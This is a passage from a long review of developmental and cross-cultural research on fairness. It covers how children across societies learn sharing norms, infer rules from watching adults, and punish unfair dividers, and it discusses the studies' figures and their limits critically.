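*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) pooled the original data from 23 such studies, which covered 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. When a partner received better treatment, the odds of refusal were about 1.3 times as high, but the data were also consistent with no effect (p = 0.09). When better food was visible, regardless of who got it, the odds were about 1.7 times as high (p = 0.03). In the most direct test, which used only trials where the animal could see better food, whether a partner received that food made no difference to refusals.

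Animals in earlier reports of inequity aversion were thus probably showing disappointment. The direct test doesn't rule out inequity aversion, because its margin of error allows a modest effect in either direction. Ritov and colleagues also left out every study of dogs because these used a different measure, and many of those studies reported a response to unequal treatment. Brosnan (2023), in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, argues that some other species respond negatively when a partner does better.

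If Ritov and colleagues are right, people did not inherit the aversion from an ancestor they share with monkeys. But it could have evolved later, in humans alone, so the animal data do not settle whether it is innate.

*Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (2025), a review of experiments with babies, reports that infants as young as four months expect equal division, and takes this as tentative support for an inborn concept of justice. But expecting others to share equally is different from giving up sweets to make it happen, so a child might be born with the expectation and still have to learn from other people when to act on it.

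### When children begin to share like local adults

If children learn how much to give up for fairness, their behaviour should become more like that of the adults around them. House, Silk and colleagues (2013), in *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, looked for this in 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults. The participants were people in Los Angeles, Fijian villagers, Aka foragers in the Central African Republic, Himba herders in Namibia, Shuar farmers in Ecuador and Martu foragers in Australia. Among the Martu, they tested only children.

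In one game, the child chose between one treat for each player and one treat for the child alone, so sharing did not reduce the number of treats the child got. In the other, the child chose between one treat for each player and two treats for the child alone. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, any β above zero is enough to make someone share in the first game, while sharing in the second requires a β of at least one half. Children also played both games without a partner, to show how often they picked the equal option for other reasons.

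When sharing was free, 60% of children chose the equal option with a partner present and 51% did so alone. When it was costly, the figures were 34% and 22%. House and colleagues compared statistical models of how these choices changed with age. For free sharing, a model with the same age trend for all six societies had a 94% probability of being the best of those compared. For costly sharing, a model with a separate trend for each society was clearly the best. Costly sharing fell in every society until middle childhood, when the societies diverged as children moved towards the behaviour of adults in their own society. Jarrett (2013), in *Comparing children's sharing tendencies across diverse human societies*, puts this change at about age seven.

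The societies hardly differ in whether children will do another child a favour that requires no sacrifice, but they do differ in what children will give up, from about the age at which American children begin to turn down an advantage. The early fall in sharing that requires a sacrifice calls for more caution, because some of the youngest children may have been choosing more or less at random. In a practice round, the age at which children came to choose two treats for each player over one for each also varied between societies.

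*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review, describes an experiment in which three- and five-year-olds from seven cultures divided food with an adult experimenter. In four of the cultures, the most common response was to keep everything. Children became less selfish with age in several cultures, but not all.

In eight societies, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) found that what people in a society judged to be the correct norm predicted how its adults shared. A newcomer who watched those adults would therefore learn something about what they approve of as well as what they do, although matching their behaviour is still not quite the same as following their norm.

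Boston College's *The emergence of cooperation* (2026) describes a more recent study that measured both children's behaviour and the local norm. Researchers tested more than 400 children aged 5 to 13 in the USA, Canada, Peru, Uganda and among the Shuar, and asked nearly 90 adults and more than 160 other children in these communities how people ought to behave. In one task, children could accept or refuse uneven divisions of sweets. Younger children tended to be self-interested. Adults in different places had different ideas of what was fair, and children's behaviour moved towards the local idea with age. The measure of each norm is rough, because the researchers asked fewer than twenty adults per community on average. But this is the most direct evidence so far that children approach a local standard, since earlier studies mostly had to infer the standard from behaviour.

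### Rules other than equal shares

In all these games, the even split counts as the fair one. *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015) tested a different rule, that people should get what they earned, with 155 children aged 4 to 11 in Germany, among the Samburu of Kenya and among the Haiǁom of Namibia. The Samburu are herders whose elders hold most of the wealth and authority. The Haiǁom live partly by gathering wild food, and they discourage people from accumulating more than others.

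Two children fished for cubes with magnetic rods. Some cubes were secretly less magnetic, so that in one condition one child caught nine and the other three, and in another each caught six. In a third condition, the experimenter did the fishing and assigned nine cubes to one child and three to the other. The children then received twelve treats in a tube, one for each cube, and divided them while the experimenter was out of the room.

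German children divided the treats in proportion to what each had caught, while Samburu children ignored who had caught more. Haiǁom children divided them more equally than either of the other groups, and merit played only a small part. BOLD's *Some basic notions of fairness are culturally constructed*, an interview about the research, adds that when both children had caught the same number, the Samburu pairs shared most unequally of the three groups. It's not clear what Samburu children went by instead of merit. Partners were the same sex and at most two years apart in age, so the seniority that governs adult life could have played little part.

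The German result shows that the envy and guilt parameters can mislead when the formula assumes the wrong standard of fairness. Under the formula, a child who catches nine cubes and keeps nine treats has a β below one half. If the same child catches six and keeps six, β appears to be at least one half, even though the child's concern for fairness may not have changed. One could repair the formula by measuring each child's share against what that child caught, but only after learning that people in this society consider the catch when judging what is fair.

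Some children may not think that fairness requires sharing. In *Taking turns or not?*, Zeidler, Herrmann and colleagues (2016) gave 168 pairs of five- to ten-year-olds a resource that they could share equally only by taking turns. Almost all the German pairs took turns immediately. Among the Samburu and Kikuyu of Kenya, one child usually took everything in the first round.

The children who took everything seem to have been following the rule as they understood it, rather than failing to follow a rule they knew. The Jacobs Foundation describes a follow-up in which children watched others play both ways, with turn-taking and with one child taking everything, and judged them. Most of the Kenyan children said that the child who took everything had played the right way, while all the German children preferred turn-taking. The Kenyan children may have thought of the game as a contest, in which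 nobody expects the winner to share.

### Two peoples in the same villages

Comparisons between distant countries mix differences in norms with differences in climate, wealth and schooling. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by comparing two peoples who share villages in the Republic of the Congo. Among the BaYaka, who are foragers, anyone who has food owes a share to whoever asks. Among the Bandongo, who fish and farm, what people owe depends on kinship, age, status and past debts.

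In a dictator game, participants aged five and over could keep two sweets or give one to an anonymous villager from their own group or the other. Lew-Levy and colleagues expected children to share like adults within their own group first, but found no evidence of this. They conclude that children learn to share both within and between groups by middle childhood, but the game gives little support for any particular age. Their model estimated that 42% of children would share before any socialisation, and that 36% to 45% of adults would, depending on the group and the recipient. Because these rates are so close, it is hard to tell when the change was complete, and estimates ranged from about five to about twenty years old. The researchers also warn that anonymous games may not reflect how people share when they mostly deal with neighbours they know.

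In interviews, 24 of 31 BaYaka adults said they had learned to share within their own group by watching and imitating others, while 22 of 35 Bandongo adults said they had learned by being told. Lew-Levy and colleagues suggest that a rule that depends on rank and debt is harder to learn by watching than a rule that everyone gets a share. They also note that BaYaka households are more crowded and closer together, so children see more sharing.

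These are adults' memories of childhood, and people probably remember being told things better than less obvious lessons. The researchers had often seen BaYaka children, sent by an adult, carrying plates of food to other households in the evening, but none of the BaYaka adults mentioned learning that way.

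## What children take from watching others

The BaYaka adults who said they had learned to share by watching were recalling something from decades earlier. In an experiment, researchers can instead show a child an unfamiliar action and see how the child interprets it. To learn a norm by watching, the child has to notice the act, judge it intentional, and take it as the way things are done rather than one person's whim. The child then has to do the same and expect others to do it too.

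A child who has learned a norm, and not just a habit, expects other people to follow it too. Two children may copy an adult equally well, but only a child who has learned the norm will object when somebody else does it differently.

### Protesting at other people's mistakes

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) measured such objections in 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds in Germany. An adult showed each child a board with a gutter at one end, pushed a block along it with a bat until the block fell into the gutter, and called this "daxing". The adult also tilted the board so that the block slid in, and treated that as a mistake. After the child had taken a turn, a puppet announced that it was going to dax, and tilted the board. In a control version, the adult presented both actions as equally possible and named neither, and the puppet said only that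 it would show the child something, then tilted the board.

Three-year-olds often corrected Max by stating a rule, such as "It does not go like this!", and they did so more when tilting was a mistake. Two-year-olds rarely stated rules. When the researchers also counted plain commands such as "Take the stick!", children of both ages protested more when tilting was a mistake. A command might only express a preference for the bat, but a child with that preference should have protested whether or not tilting was a mistake.

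In a further experiment, another 24 three-year-olds all learned the same game with building blocks. Max then said either that he would play too or that he would rather build something, and in both cases he built something. The children protested far more when he had said he would play. A group of 24 two-year-olds did the same with a simpler game, though again mostly through commands. Both age groups seemed to understand that the rule applied only to someone who was playing.

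*Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) examines how much this method can reveal about early normative understanding. One difficulty is that whenever Max made a mistake, he had also said one thing and done another, so a child with no idea of a rule might still object. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* objects more broadly that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so these studies are limited evidence of how children acquire norms. A player who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess, whereas a child who keeps all the sweets is still dividing them, only unfairly.

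Children start making simpler corrections earlier. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, taught infants a simple game-like action and found that the infants corrected people who did it differently. Schmidt and Rakoczy think that children of this age may understand an agreement about how "we" do something without yet understanding that a rule applies to everybody.

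### How a single act becomes a rule

Infants can already make some of the distinctions needed to learn norms by watching others. From about 14 to 18 months, they copy deliberate acts but not accidental ones that look much the same. Around their first birthday, they expect different people to use an object or a word in the same way, but they do not expect them to share tastes.

*Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011) tested which cues lead a child to see a rule. The researchers showed 64 three-year-olds an adult doing something with unfamiliar objects, and the adult never said that this was the right way. For half the children, he handled the objects as if he knew them well. For the rest, he seemed puzzled by them and to be making the action up. The researchers also varied whether he was teaching: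 he either called the child by name and made eye contact, or was a stranger busy at another table who never looked at the child. The puppet Max then did something different with the objects. This time he said only "Now I have that", so he hadn't announced one action and then done another.

On average, children protested in about 2.5 of the four tasks when the adult had seemed to know what he was doing, and in 1.1 when he had seemed to improvise. Whether he addressed them made no difference. This result counts against the theory of natural pedagogy, which holds that signals such as eye contact prompt children to treat what they see as general knowledge.

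The children also copied the confident adult more faithfully, so they might have protested only because Max's action differed from their own. But the difference in protest remained even among tasks in which children had copied the action in full, where they protested about 70% of the time if the adult had seemed confident and 42% if he had seemed to improvise. Copying an act and treating it as a rule are therefore partly separate, and someone who recorded only what the children did with the objects would miss the difference.

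*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, a 2016 study by Schmidt and others, gave children even fewer cues. Three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take junk out of a rubbish bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. They copied the action, and protested when somebody else used the junk differently. They did not treat the action as a rule if the adult had marked it as an accident. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Children overeagerly seeking social rules* points out that children infer rules even where adults see none.

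This fits the earlier experiment, in which 17 of the 32 children who saw the adult improvise still protested at least once, compared with 29 of the 32 who saw him act confidently. Schmidt and Rakoczy suggest that this eagerness to infer rules helps children learn many customs quickly. A child who wrongly believes in a rule about snail shells presumably loses little, and other people will soon correct the child.

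Researchers disagree about how children infer a rule from a single act. Heyes argues that early norm learning is ordinary learning of statistical patterns in behaviour, and that truly normative thought comes considerably later. A child who only counted how often people did things would learn almost nothing from one act. But a three-year-old has seen adults handle thousands of objects, and may have learned that when one adult does something on purpose, others usually do it the same way. That could be enough for the child to see one act as a rule.

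### Copying steps that do nothing

When an adult demonstrates how to open a puzzle box, preschool children tend to copy every step, including steps that plainly do nothing to open it. Psychologists call this overimitation. Children might believe that the useless steps help, or they might see them as part of how one opens the box.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) tested these explanations by showing children the same sequence with the emphasis on either the method or the result. Children who believed that a useless step helped would have reason to copy it in both cases, whereas children who saw it as part of the procedure should copy it more when the adult stressed the method, and should object if a puppet left it out. In their review, Schmidt and Rakoczy conclude that the evidence favours the second explanation. Children leave out the useless steps when the aim is to be efficient, and they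 protest when someone reaches the goal without performing the whole sequence.

Overimitation is more common in some societies than in others. *Give as I give* (Blake, Corbit and colleagues, 2016) describes research in the Central African Republic in which the children of Ngandu farmers copied a great deal and the children of neighbouring Aka foragers copied very little. In another study it cites, children in Vanuatu copied more than American children when an adult presented a task as practical, with words like "I am going to make a necklace". When the adult said "Everyone does it like this", the two groups copied equally. Children in Vanuatu and America may therefore differ more in how readily they assume an action is a convention than in how they respond to conventions.

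### From "they do" to "they should"

Outside the laboratory, a child usually sees many people do the same thing. When Roberts and colleagues told children that most members of an invented group, the Hibbles, wear red, the children inferred that a new Hibble *should* wear red. In *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues found that information about how common a behaviour was influenced what 234 American children aged six to nine thought people should do.

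In Bicchieri's terms, these children inferred a normative expectation from an empirical one. This is often a good guess, because people tend to approve of what most of them do. It fails when what people do differs from what they approve of, as in the littered car park, where a child who reasoned this way would conclude that dropping handbills was fine.

Children do not treat every majority as an authority. In one experiment that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, three-year-olds and several puppets decided on a rule for a new game. The children enforced the rule against a player who broke it if everyone had agreed to it, but let the player carry on if there had been dissent, even when 90% had been in favour. Children may readily infer a rule from what most people already do, but be unwilling to accept a new rule just because most people want it. They can also forget that a rule was a choice. Five-year-olds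 who had worked out their own way of cooperating on a task taught it to newcomers as a general fact, with phrases such as "One should do it this way!"

### Generous and stingy examples

None of these rules required the children to give anything up, but sharing does. By the age of three, many children say that shares should be equal but don't share equally themselves. Blake and colleagues tested whether a parent's example changes how much children give. They studied 163 parent–child pairs in Boston and 154 in villages in Andhra Pradesh, India, with children aged three to eight. While their child watched, some parents gave away nine of their ten sweets and others gave away one, as the researchers had privately asked them to. In a control group, parents made their choice behind a screen. All the children then divided ten sweets of their own behind the screen, where nobody could see them.

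| What the child gave | What the parent did | USA | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one sweet | Chose out of sight | 2% | 0% |
| Exactly one sweet | Gave one | 25% | 43% |
| More than five sweets | Chose out of sight | 8% | 7% |
| More than five sweets | Gave nine | 7% | 43% |

American and Indian children both gave less after seeing a stingy parent, but only the Indian children gave more after seeing a generous one. The two control groups gave about the same, so the Indian children were not simply more generous. The stingy example reduced giving among American children of all ages, whereas Indian three- and four-year-olds were not affected by either example, and older Indian children followed both.

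The Fehr–Schmidt formula cannot explain the Indian children who gave more than half. Each sweet a child gives away after the fifth leaves the child with one sweet fewer and two further behind the recipient, so the child's utility under the formula falls, however large α and β are. These children must have wanted something else, such as to do as their parent did or to follow what looked like the rule.

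Blake and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the countries. The first is that Indian parents in this region emphasise obedience, while American parents emphasise independence, so Indian children may have seen the parent's choice as the way to do the task, and American children may have seen it as an option they could follow when it suited them. The second is that American children may already have believed that nobody has to give more than an equal share, so a parent who gave nine sweets would have gone beyond a rule they knew.

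Earlier experiments fit the idea of an upper limit. In several of them, Western schoolchildren saw an adult give away more than half, but on average still gave less than half. They gave more than half in one study where the adult said that they "should" give, and in another where the experimenter praised the adult for giving.

In *Young children selectively adopt sharing norms*, 249 Scottish children aged four to eight saw either a generous norm or an equal one. The generous norm raised their donations slightly, and the equal one made no difference compared with a control group. These results complicate the idea that children will follow an example up to half but no further. If that were so, the equal norm should have had the clearer effect, unless most children were already giving about half. The paper attributes the small increase to a strong preference for equality, and suggests that aversion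 to receiving less than others limits the effect of a generous example.

A stingy example may work partly by giving children permission to be selfish. *Preschoolers agree to and enforce prosocial but not selfish sharing norms* reports that preschoolers agreed to and enforced a rule that everyone shares half, but did not do the same for a selfish rule. Children who follow a stingy parent may therefore not have concluded that people ought to be stingy. But permission alone would not explain why so many gave exactly one sweet when they could have given none, so some were evidently copying the amount.

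### Telling children what is right

Telling children what people should give has a more consistent effect than showing them. *Modeling Social Norms Influences Costly Sharing* describes an experiment by McAuliffe, Raihani and Dunham (2017) in which an experimenter told American children that it was normal to give either 80% or 20% of their rewards to another child. Children gave more in the first case and less in the second, and the effect did not change with age. So American children can follow a norm of giving away more than half, though the ones in Boston did not adopt it from a parent's example. The two studies differ in several other ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that the words made the difference.

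*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of words on a much larger scale. The study included 833 children aged 4 to 17 in eight societies, from Berlin and Phoenix to the Hadza foragers of Tanzania. Each child chose whether to keep two rewards or keep one and give the other to an anonymous child who was not present.

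Beforehand, the child watched a short video of a local adult thinking aloud about the options. In one version, the adult called sharing right and keeping both rewards wrong. In another, the adult said the opposite, and in a neutral version, the adult called both "ok". The adult never made a choice, so the child heard a judgement but saw no behaviour to copy. The researchers compared all three versions in six of the societies, with 720 children.

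Hearing that sharing was right made the odds of sharing about 4.3 times as high as after the neutral video. Hearing that it was wrong cut the odds to a little over a third. A child who would otherwise share 30% of the time would share about 65% of the time after the generous video and 14% after the selfish one. The generous message seems to have had the larger effect, the reverse of what Blake and colleagues found in Boston. But the margins of error overlap, and in some places children shared so rarely after the neutral video that the selfish message could hardly lower the rate further.

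The short video probably changed what these children thought people approved of, rather than how much they disliked being ahead, and they shared or kept the rewards accordingly. That is close to the conditional preference that defines a social norm in Bicchieri's account. The children could also have chosen out of obedience. Before choosing, they all had to answer questions to show they remembered which option the adult had called right and which wrong, and it may then have felt awkward to pick the wrong one.

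House and colleagues found that the effect of the generous message became reliable at about age six or seven and seemed to grow after that, while the effect of the selfish message did not clearly change with age. A statistical model in which children developed the same way in every society fit the data better than one with a separate pattern for each society.

Children who saw the neutral video began to share like the adults around them at about eight, and the resemblance was reliable from about ten. House and colleagues conclude that children everywhere become more willing to follow norms even when this means giving something up, and that their sharing comes to differ from place to place because the norms differ. The ages are consistent with this conclusion, although many other abilities develop over the same years. In Berlin and Phoenix, children responded to the videos by the age of four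 but did not yet share like local adults. The researchers suggest that these young children were doing what they thought adults wanted, and had not yet developed a general interest in following norms.

The researchers also could not tell whether older children were following what adults did or what adults thought right. Each predicted the children's choices on its own, but neither did so reliably when the researchers put both into one model. The two differed in Phoenix, where about half the adults shared but many more than half judged the generous message to be the correct one. In Pune and on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu, adults were split about equally in both their choices and their judgements, and older children shared less than the adults. House and colleagues suspect that children have trouble finding the local norm when adults disagree about it.

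### Whom children copy

Blake and colleagues asked parents in Boston and Andhra Pradesh whom children learn to share from. In Boston, 83% named parents, as did 73% in Andhra Pradesh. Over a fifth of the American parents also named siblings or cousins, and about as many named peers. Fewer than a tenth of the Indian parents named either group.

Parents may have less influence than they think. Among the Agta, children's generosity tracked the generosity of the adults in their camp but not that of their own parents. Blake's study also suggests an influence outside the family, because Indian children began to follow the examples at five or six, when they start school. Blake and colleagues suggest that teachers there may teach children to be generous, and that American children, who often start preschool at three, may learn from its rules and from their classmates that giving half is enough. They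 did not test this, and since every adult in their experiment was the child's own parent, they could not compare parents with teachers or strangers.

The evidence on groups that Schmidt and Rakoczy review is more about whom children correct than whom they copy. Young children criticise members of their own group more than outsiders for breaking an arbitrary game rule, as though the rule belonged to the group, but they apply rules against harming people equally to both. Schmidt and Rakoczy also count fair sharing as a moral rule. Yet ideas of fairness vary between societies, much as conventions do, so a child who thinks everyone must share the local way will sometimes condemn people who are correctly following their own society's way.

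### Minutes of watching and years of living somewhere

Research on much younger children inspired Oliveira and colleagues to train AI on people's behaviour. *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn*, an announcement from I-LABS, the University of Washington institute where Meltzoff works, describes a study of 19-month-olds. Infants from Latino and Asian households were more prone to altruism than those from other backgrounds. Meltzoff's explanation is that parents act in the general way they want their children to act, for example by sharing and caring for others, rather than drilling them in one task.

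That is plausible, but comparing households cannot show that watching was the cause, because families may also differ in how many siblings an infant has, how often adults ask infants to hand things over, and how warmly they respond when infants do. The result is also surprising in children so young. In House's study, children's sharing came to resemble that of local adults only at about eight, and Indian three- and four-year-olds did not follow their parents' example at all. Perhaps infants' altruism has different causes from giving up sweets to an unseen child.

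In a study that House and colleagues cite, children who lived through civil war between the ages of 7 and 12 became markedly more egalitarian in how they shared, and this seemed to persist into adulthood. Children aged 3 to 6 at the time did not show this change. This is further evidence that middle childhood matters, though war changes far more in a child's life than the behaviour the child sees.

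By comparison, the children in Blake's study saw a parent divide ten sweets once, possibly after years of seeing the same parent behave differently. The children in House's study heard a stranger's opinion in one short video. Neither study tested whether the effect lasted until the next day. Both compared children of different ages rather than following the same children as they grew up, so they cannot show whether the children who see the most sharing at home become the most generous ten-year-olds.

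## What punishment teaches and what it reveals

Children also see what happens to people who don't share. Suppose Ben keeps all six sweets. Anna has sweets of her own and no claim on Ben's, but she gives up one of hers so that the teacher will take his away, while Clara looks on. Ben learns that he can lose his sweets if he keeps them all, and Clara learns, without trying it herself, that somebody in the class objects. An observer also learns something about Anna's norms, because she gave up a sweet to enforce a rule even though Ben hadn't harmed her by breaking it.

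These effects don't always occur together. Ben may share next time and still think he did nothing wrong. Clara may decide that Anna just dislikes Ben. Anna may be trying to impress the teacher.

Anna's act is third-party punishment, in which someone unaffected by a wrong penalizes the wrongdoer. Researchers value it as evidence because it rules out some selfish motives. *Punishment*, an article on why people and other animals punish, notes that victims who punish may benefit if the culprit then treats them better or if bystanders become warier of cheating them. A third party who will never meet the culprit again has less to gain, although a reputation for punishing may still help them in dealings with other people.

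### What children will pay to stop

McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues, in *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing* (2025), gave 535 children aged 5 to 15 a choice like Anna's. Each child heard about two absent children, both fictitious, one of whom had divided six rewards between them. The divider had split the rewards equally (3–3) in six rounds and kept everything (6–0) in another six. Each time, the child put one of their own sweets into a green opening, which let the split stand, or a red one, which cancelled it and left both absent children with nothing. Children got all their sweets back at the end in the free version, but in the costly version they lost every sweet they had put into the red opening.

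Children at every site punished selfish splits more than equal ones. The table converts the team's estimates for each country into odds.

| Country | Children | Odds of punishing 6–0 relative to 3–3 | Difference between 6–0 and 3–3 among older children | Effect of having to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 106 | 50 times | Larger | Less punishment |
| India | 49 | 3.6 times | Larger | Not clear |
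| Peru | 93 | 3.9 times | Larger | Not clear |
| Uganda | 95 | 1.8 times | Not clear | More punishment of 6–0 |
| USA | 62 | 8.2 times | Larger | Less punishment |
| Vanuatu | 130 | 5.8 times | Smaller | Not clear |

The model implies that a Canadian girl of average age would punish about 77% of selfish splits and 6% of equal ones. For a Ugandan girl, the figures are 33% and 21%.

Envy of the divider is unlikely to explain the difference. For three people, the Fehr–Schmidt formula averages each penalty over the other two. To a child who keeps one sweet and lets the split stand, a 6–0 split is worth 1 − 2.5α − 0.5β and a 3–3 split is worth 1 − 2α. Giving up the sweet to cancel either split leaves all three with nothing, which is worth 0. A child with an α above one half would therefore give up the sweet to cancel equal splits as well. When cancelling is free, even a slightly envious child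 would cancel every split, yet children mostly let the equal ones stand.

A dislike of inequality between other people is harder to rule out as a motive. Cancelling a 6–0 split makes the two absent children equal, so a child might do it without thinking that the divider deserved a penalty. Arini, Wiggs and Kenward (2021), in *Moral Duty and Equalisation Concerns Motivate Children's Third-Party Punishment*, attribute children's punishment to both kinds of motive. Earlier American studies cited by McAuliffe and colleagues found that as children get older, they increasingly match the size of a penalty to the size of the inequality, as they would if they wanted to equalise. But the studies also found that children would rather punish the culprit than compensate the victim, which suggests a further motive, because compensation can also make shares more equal.

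In Peru and India, children punished selfish dividers, although children from the same areas had not reliably refused to receive more than a partner in the inequity game. This may be partly because a child who refuses a 4–1 split gives up four sweets, while one who punishes a divider gives up at most one. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that children find it easier to stand on principle when their own share isn't at stake. Someone who watched only what children there accepted for themselves could therefore miss a rule they were ready to enforce on others.

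The children's stated views were more uniform than their behaviour. After the game, the researchers asked children everywhere except Vanuatu about sharing and intervening. Overall, children chose 3–3 as the right way to divide six things in 94% of answers, and said that keeping all six was not OK in 96%. In 96% of answers about two stories of other kinds of misbehaviour, they favoured a witness who stepped in over one who did nothing. The game's twelve rounds of 3–3 and 6–0 splits may have suggested some of these answers.

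### Uganda and Vanuatu

Having to give up a sweet lowered the odds of punishing by roughly 60% in Canada and the USA, for both equal and selfish splits. In Uganda, children were more likely to punish selfish splits when they had to give up a sweet than when punishing was free. Older Ugandan children seemed to account for this. They punished selfish splits more than younger children did when it meant giving up a sweet, and less when punishing was free, but the evidence for this age pattern was borderline (p = 0.055).

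McAuliffe and colleagues speculate that people in the Ugandan children's community may disapprove of interfering in a dispute unless one has something at stake, and that giving something up to punish made the interference legitimate. If they are right, a norm about who may punish affected how children enforced the norm of sharing. Someone who saw these children let a selfish split stand when punishing required no sacrifice might wrongly conclude that they did not mind the selfishness.

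In Vanuatu, the difference between how much children punished selfish and equal splits seemed to shrink with age, but this may be because the researchers combined 42 children from Efate, an urban site, with 88 from Tanna, a rural one. In Efate, the odds of punishing a selfish split were about 42 times the odds of punishing an equal one. In Tanna, where children rarely punished anybody, they were 1.7 times as high. The Efate children were also about two years younger on average, so punishment could appear to decline with age even if no child punished less while growing up. Adults in larger communities also tend to punish more, possibly because gossip and reputation do less to keep strangers honest.

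McAuliffe and colleagues did not publicly register their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. This matters little for the general preference for punishing selfishness, which is strong. But they arrived at their explanations for Uganda and Vanuatu after seeing unexpected results, and a new sample could easily overturn those explanations. The study also used only the most extreme unfair split, so it cannot show how selfish a divider must be before children in each place object.

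### Correcting a peer

Most everyday sanctions are milder than losing six sweets. *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues, 2022) examines how 376 children aged five to eight correct one another. The children came from Leipzig, Pune and La Plata in Argentina, and from five rural peoples: the Haiǁom, the Kikuyu, the Samburu, the Quechua of Bolivia and the Wichí of Argentina.

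An adult on video taught half of the children to sort blocks by colour and the other half by shape, presenting each rule as the way to play the game. One child then watched another play. When the player had learned the other rule, and so seemed to be getting it wrong, the watching child intervened about 3.6 times as often as when both had learned the same rule.

The effect was largest among the Haiǁom children, whose society has an egalitarian tradition and tolerates disobedience in children. Kanngiesser and colleagues had expected it to be smallest there. Children in Leipzig intervened least. The researchers suggest that the game resembled the rough, unsupervised play that Haiǁom children are used to. To explain the Leipzig result, they cite a survey in which German adults thought it less appropriate to confront a rule-breaker than Indian and Argentinian adults did.

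The form of the correction varied too. Children in the five rural groups mostly used commands, such as "No, don't do it", while children in the cities stated the rule about as often as they gave commands. Many corrections were wordless, such as pointing or moving a block. "You should put red on red" gives the player the rule, but "no" only marks a move as wrong, so the player has to work out why.

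Only 20 of the 188 players switched to the watching child's rule. Those 20 had received an average of 22 corrections, while the others had received 9. A player who gave in early would presumably have received fewer corrections, so the difference suggests that persistence worked, although persistent children may also be more persuasive in other ways. It is less surprising that so few switched, since each player had learned a rule from an adult and had no reason to think the other child knew better.

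These children corrected each other at an age when many children do not yet reliably give up something of their own to punish others. Correcting someone requires little sacrifice, and Kanngiesser and colleagues cite other studies in which German and North American children punished at younger ages when they had to give up little or nothing. Corrections are therefore weaker evidence of how much a child cares about a rule than punishments that require a larger sacrifice.

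### Whether children can learn to punish anything

Salali, Juda and Henrich describe a theory of cultural evolution in which people can learn to punish any behaviour, including behaviour that helps the group. If the theory is right, children should be able to learn to punish people for sharing equally.

House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment*, studied 603 children aged 4 to 14 in Berlin, Phoenix, La Plata and Pune and among the Shuar and the Wichí. The children had just taken part in House's experiment on sharing, in which an adult on video called sharing right or wrong. They then learned about another player who had either taken one token and left one for someone else (1–1), or taken two and left none (2–0). Each child had three tokens and could give one up to take one away from that player.

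Before choosing, the children watched another video. In one version, an adult said it was good to take a token from a selfish player and bad to take one from a player who had shared. In another, the adult said the opposite, and in a neutral version, the adult said either was OK.

After the neutral video, children punished selfish players more than equal sharers. With all six societies combined, this difference was reliable by about age nine. In La Plata, Phoenix and Pune, the message in favour of punishing selfishness widened the difference, reliably by age nine or ten. The opposite message did not reliably narrow it at any age, and neither message made children more or less likely to punish equal sharers. In the other three societies, the videos had no clear effect, though those samples included only 32 Shuar and 61 Wichí children.

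Children had understood the unwelcome message, since they had to report correctly what the adult had called good before they could go on. A wish to save tokens does not by itself explain this asymmetry, because punishing a selfish player cost the same. In the sharing experiment, children in all six places had followed the message of similar videos.

House and colleagues think that children interpreted the videos based on what they already believed. Children in La Plata, Phoenix and Pune may have been unsure whether selfish people deserve a penalty, but certain that equal sharers do not. A stranger's opinion could then sway them about selfish people but not about equal sharers. Children in Berlin may have been certain on both points, which would explain why neither message affected them.

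Another possible explanation is that children dislike unequal outcomes. Taking a token from a selfish player narrows the gap from 2–0 to 1–0, while taking one from an equal sharer creates a gap by turning 1–1 into 0–1. Children with this dislike would resist penalizing the equal sharer whatever they thought about punishment.

Either way, the asymmetry counts against the idea that children will adopt whatever norm an adult states. It does not show that the preference for punishing selfishness is innate, because the beliefs that a short video failed to change may come from years of teaching. There is some evidence that the preference has an earlier source. In *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants* (Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2022), eight-month-olds could make a stone crush a character on a screen by looking at it. The infants increasingly looked at characters that had behaved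 antisocially. But they gave up nothing by looking, and the study tested their response to antisocial behaviour in general, not to unequal splits.

*Transmission and development of costly punishment in children* (Salali, Juda and Henrich, 2015) seems to contradict House's result. In Vancouver, 245 children aged three to eight watched a video of another child, the model, who could give up one sticker to take two from somebody who had divided four. They then faced the same choice with a new pair of children. Of those who had seen the model punish an equal split, 74% punished one too, compared with 12% of those who had seen the model leave one unpunished and 41% of those who had not seen the model's decision.

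So children will punish an equal split if they have just watched someone do it. But they may have been copying a move in an unfamiliar game without concluding that equal sharing was wrong. The person they watched had called the equal split fair before punishing it, and so gave them no reason to condemn it. The results were the same when Salali and colleagues excluded children whose judgment of the split differed from local norms. Even children who thought an equal split fair were apparently willing to give something up to punish it.

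The 41% also suggests that many children thought the experimenter wanted them to do something with their stickers, as Salali and colleagues acknowledge. They offered a hand clap as an alternative, but this did not reduce punishment. The Vancouver result is therefore good evidence that acts of punishment can spread by imitation, but weaker evidence that children can learn any norm this way.

### Sharing after a penalty

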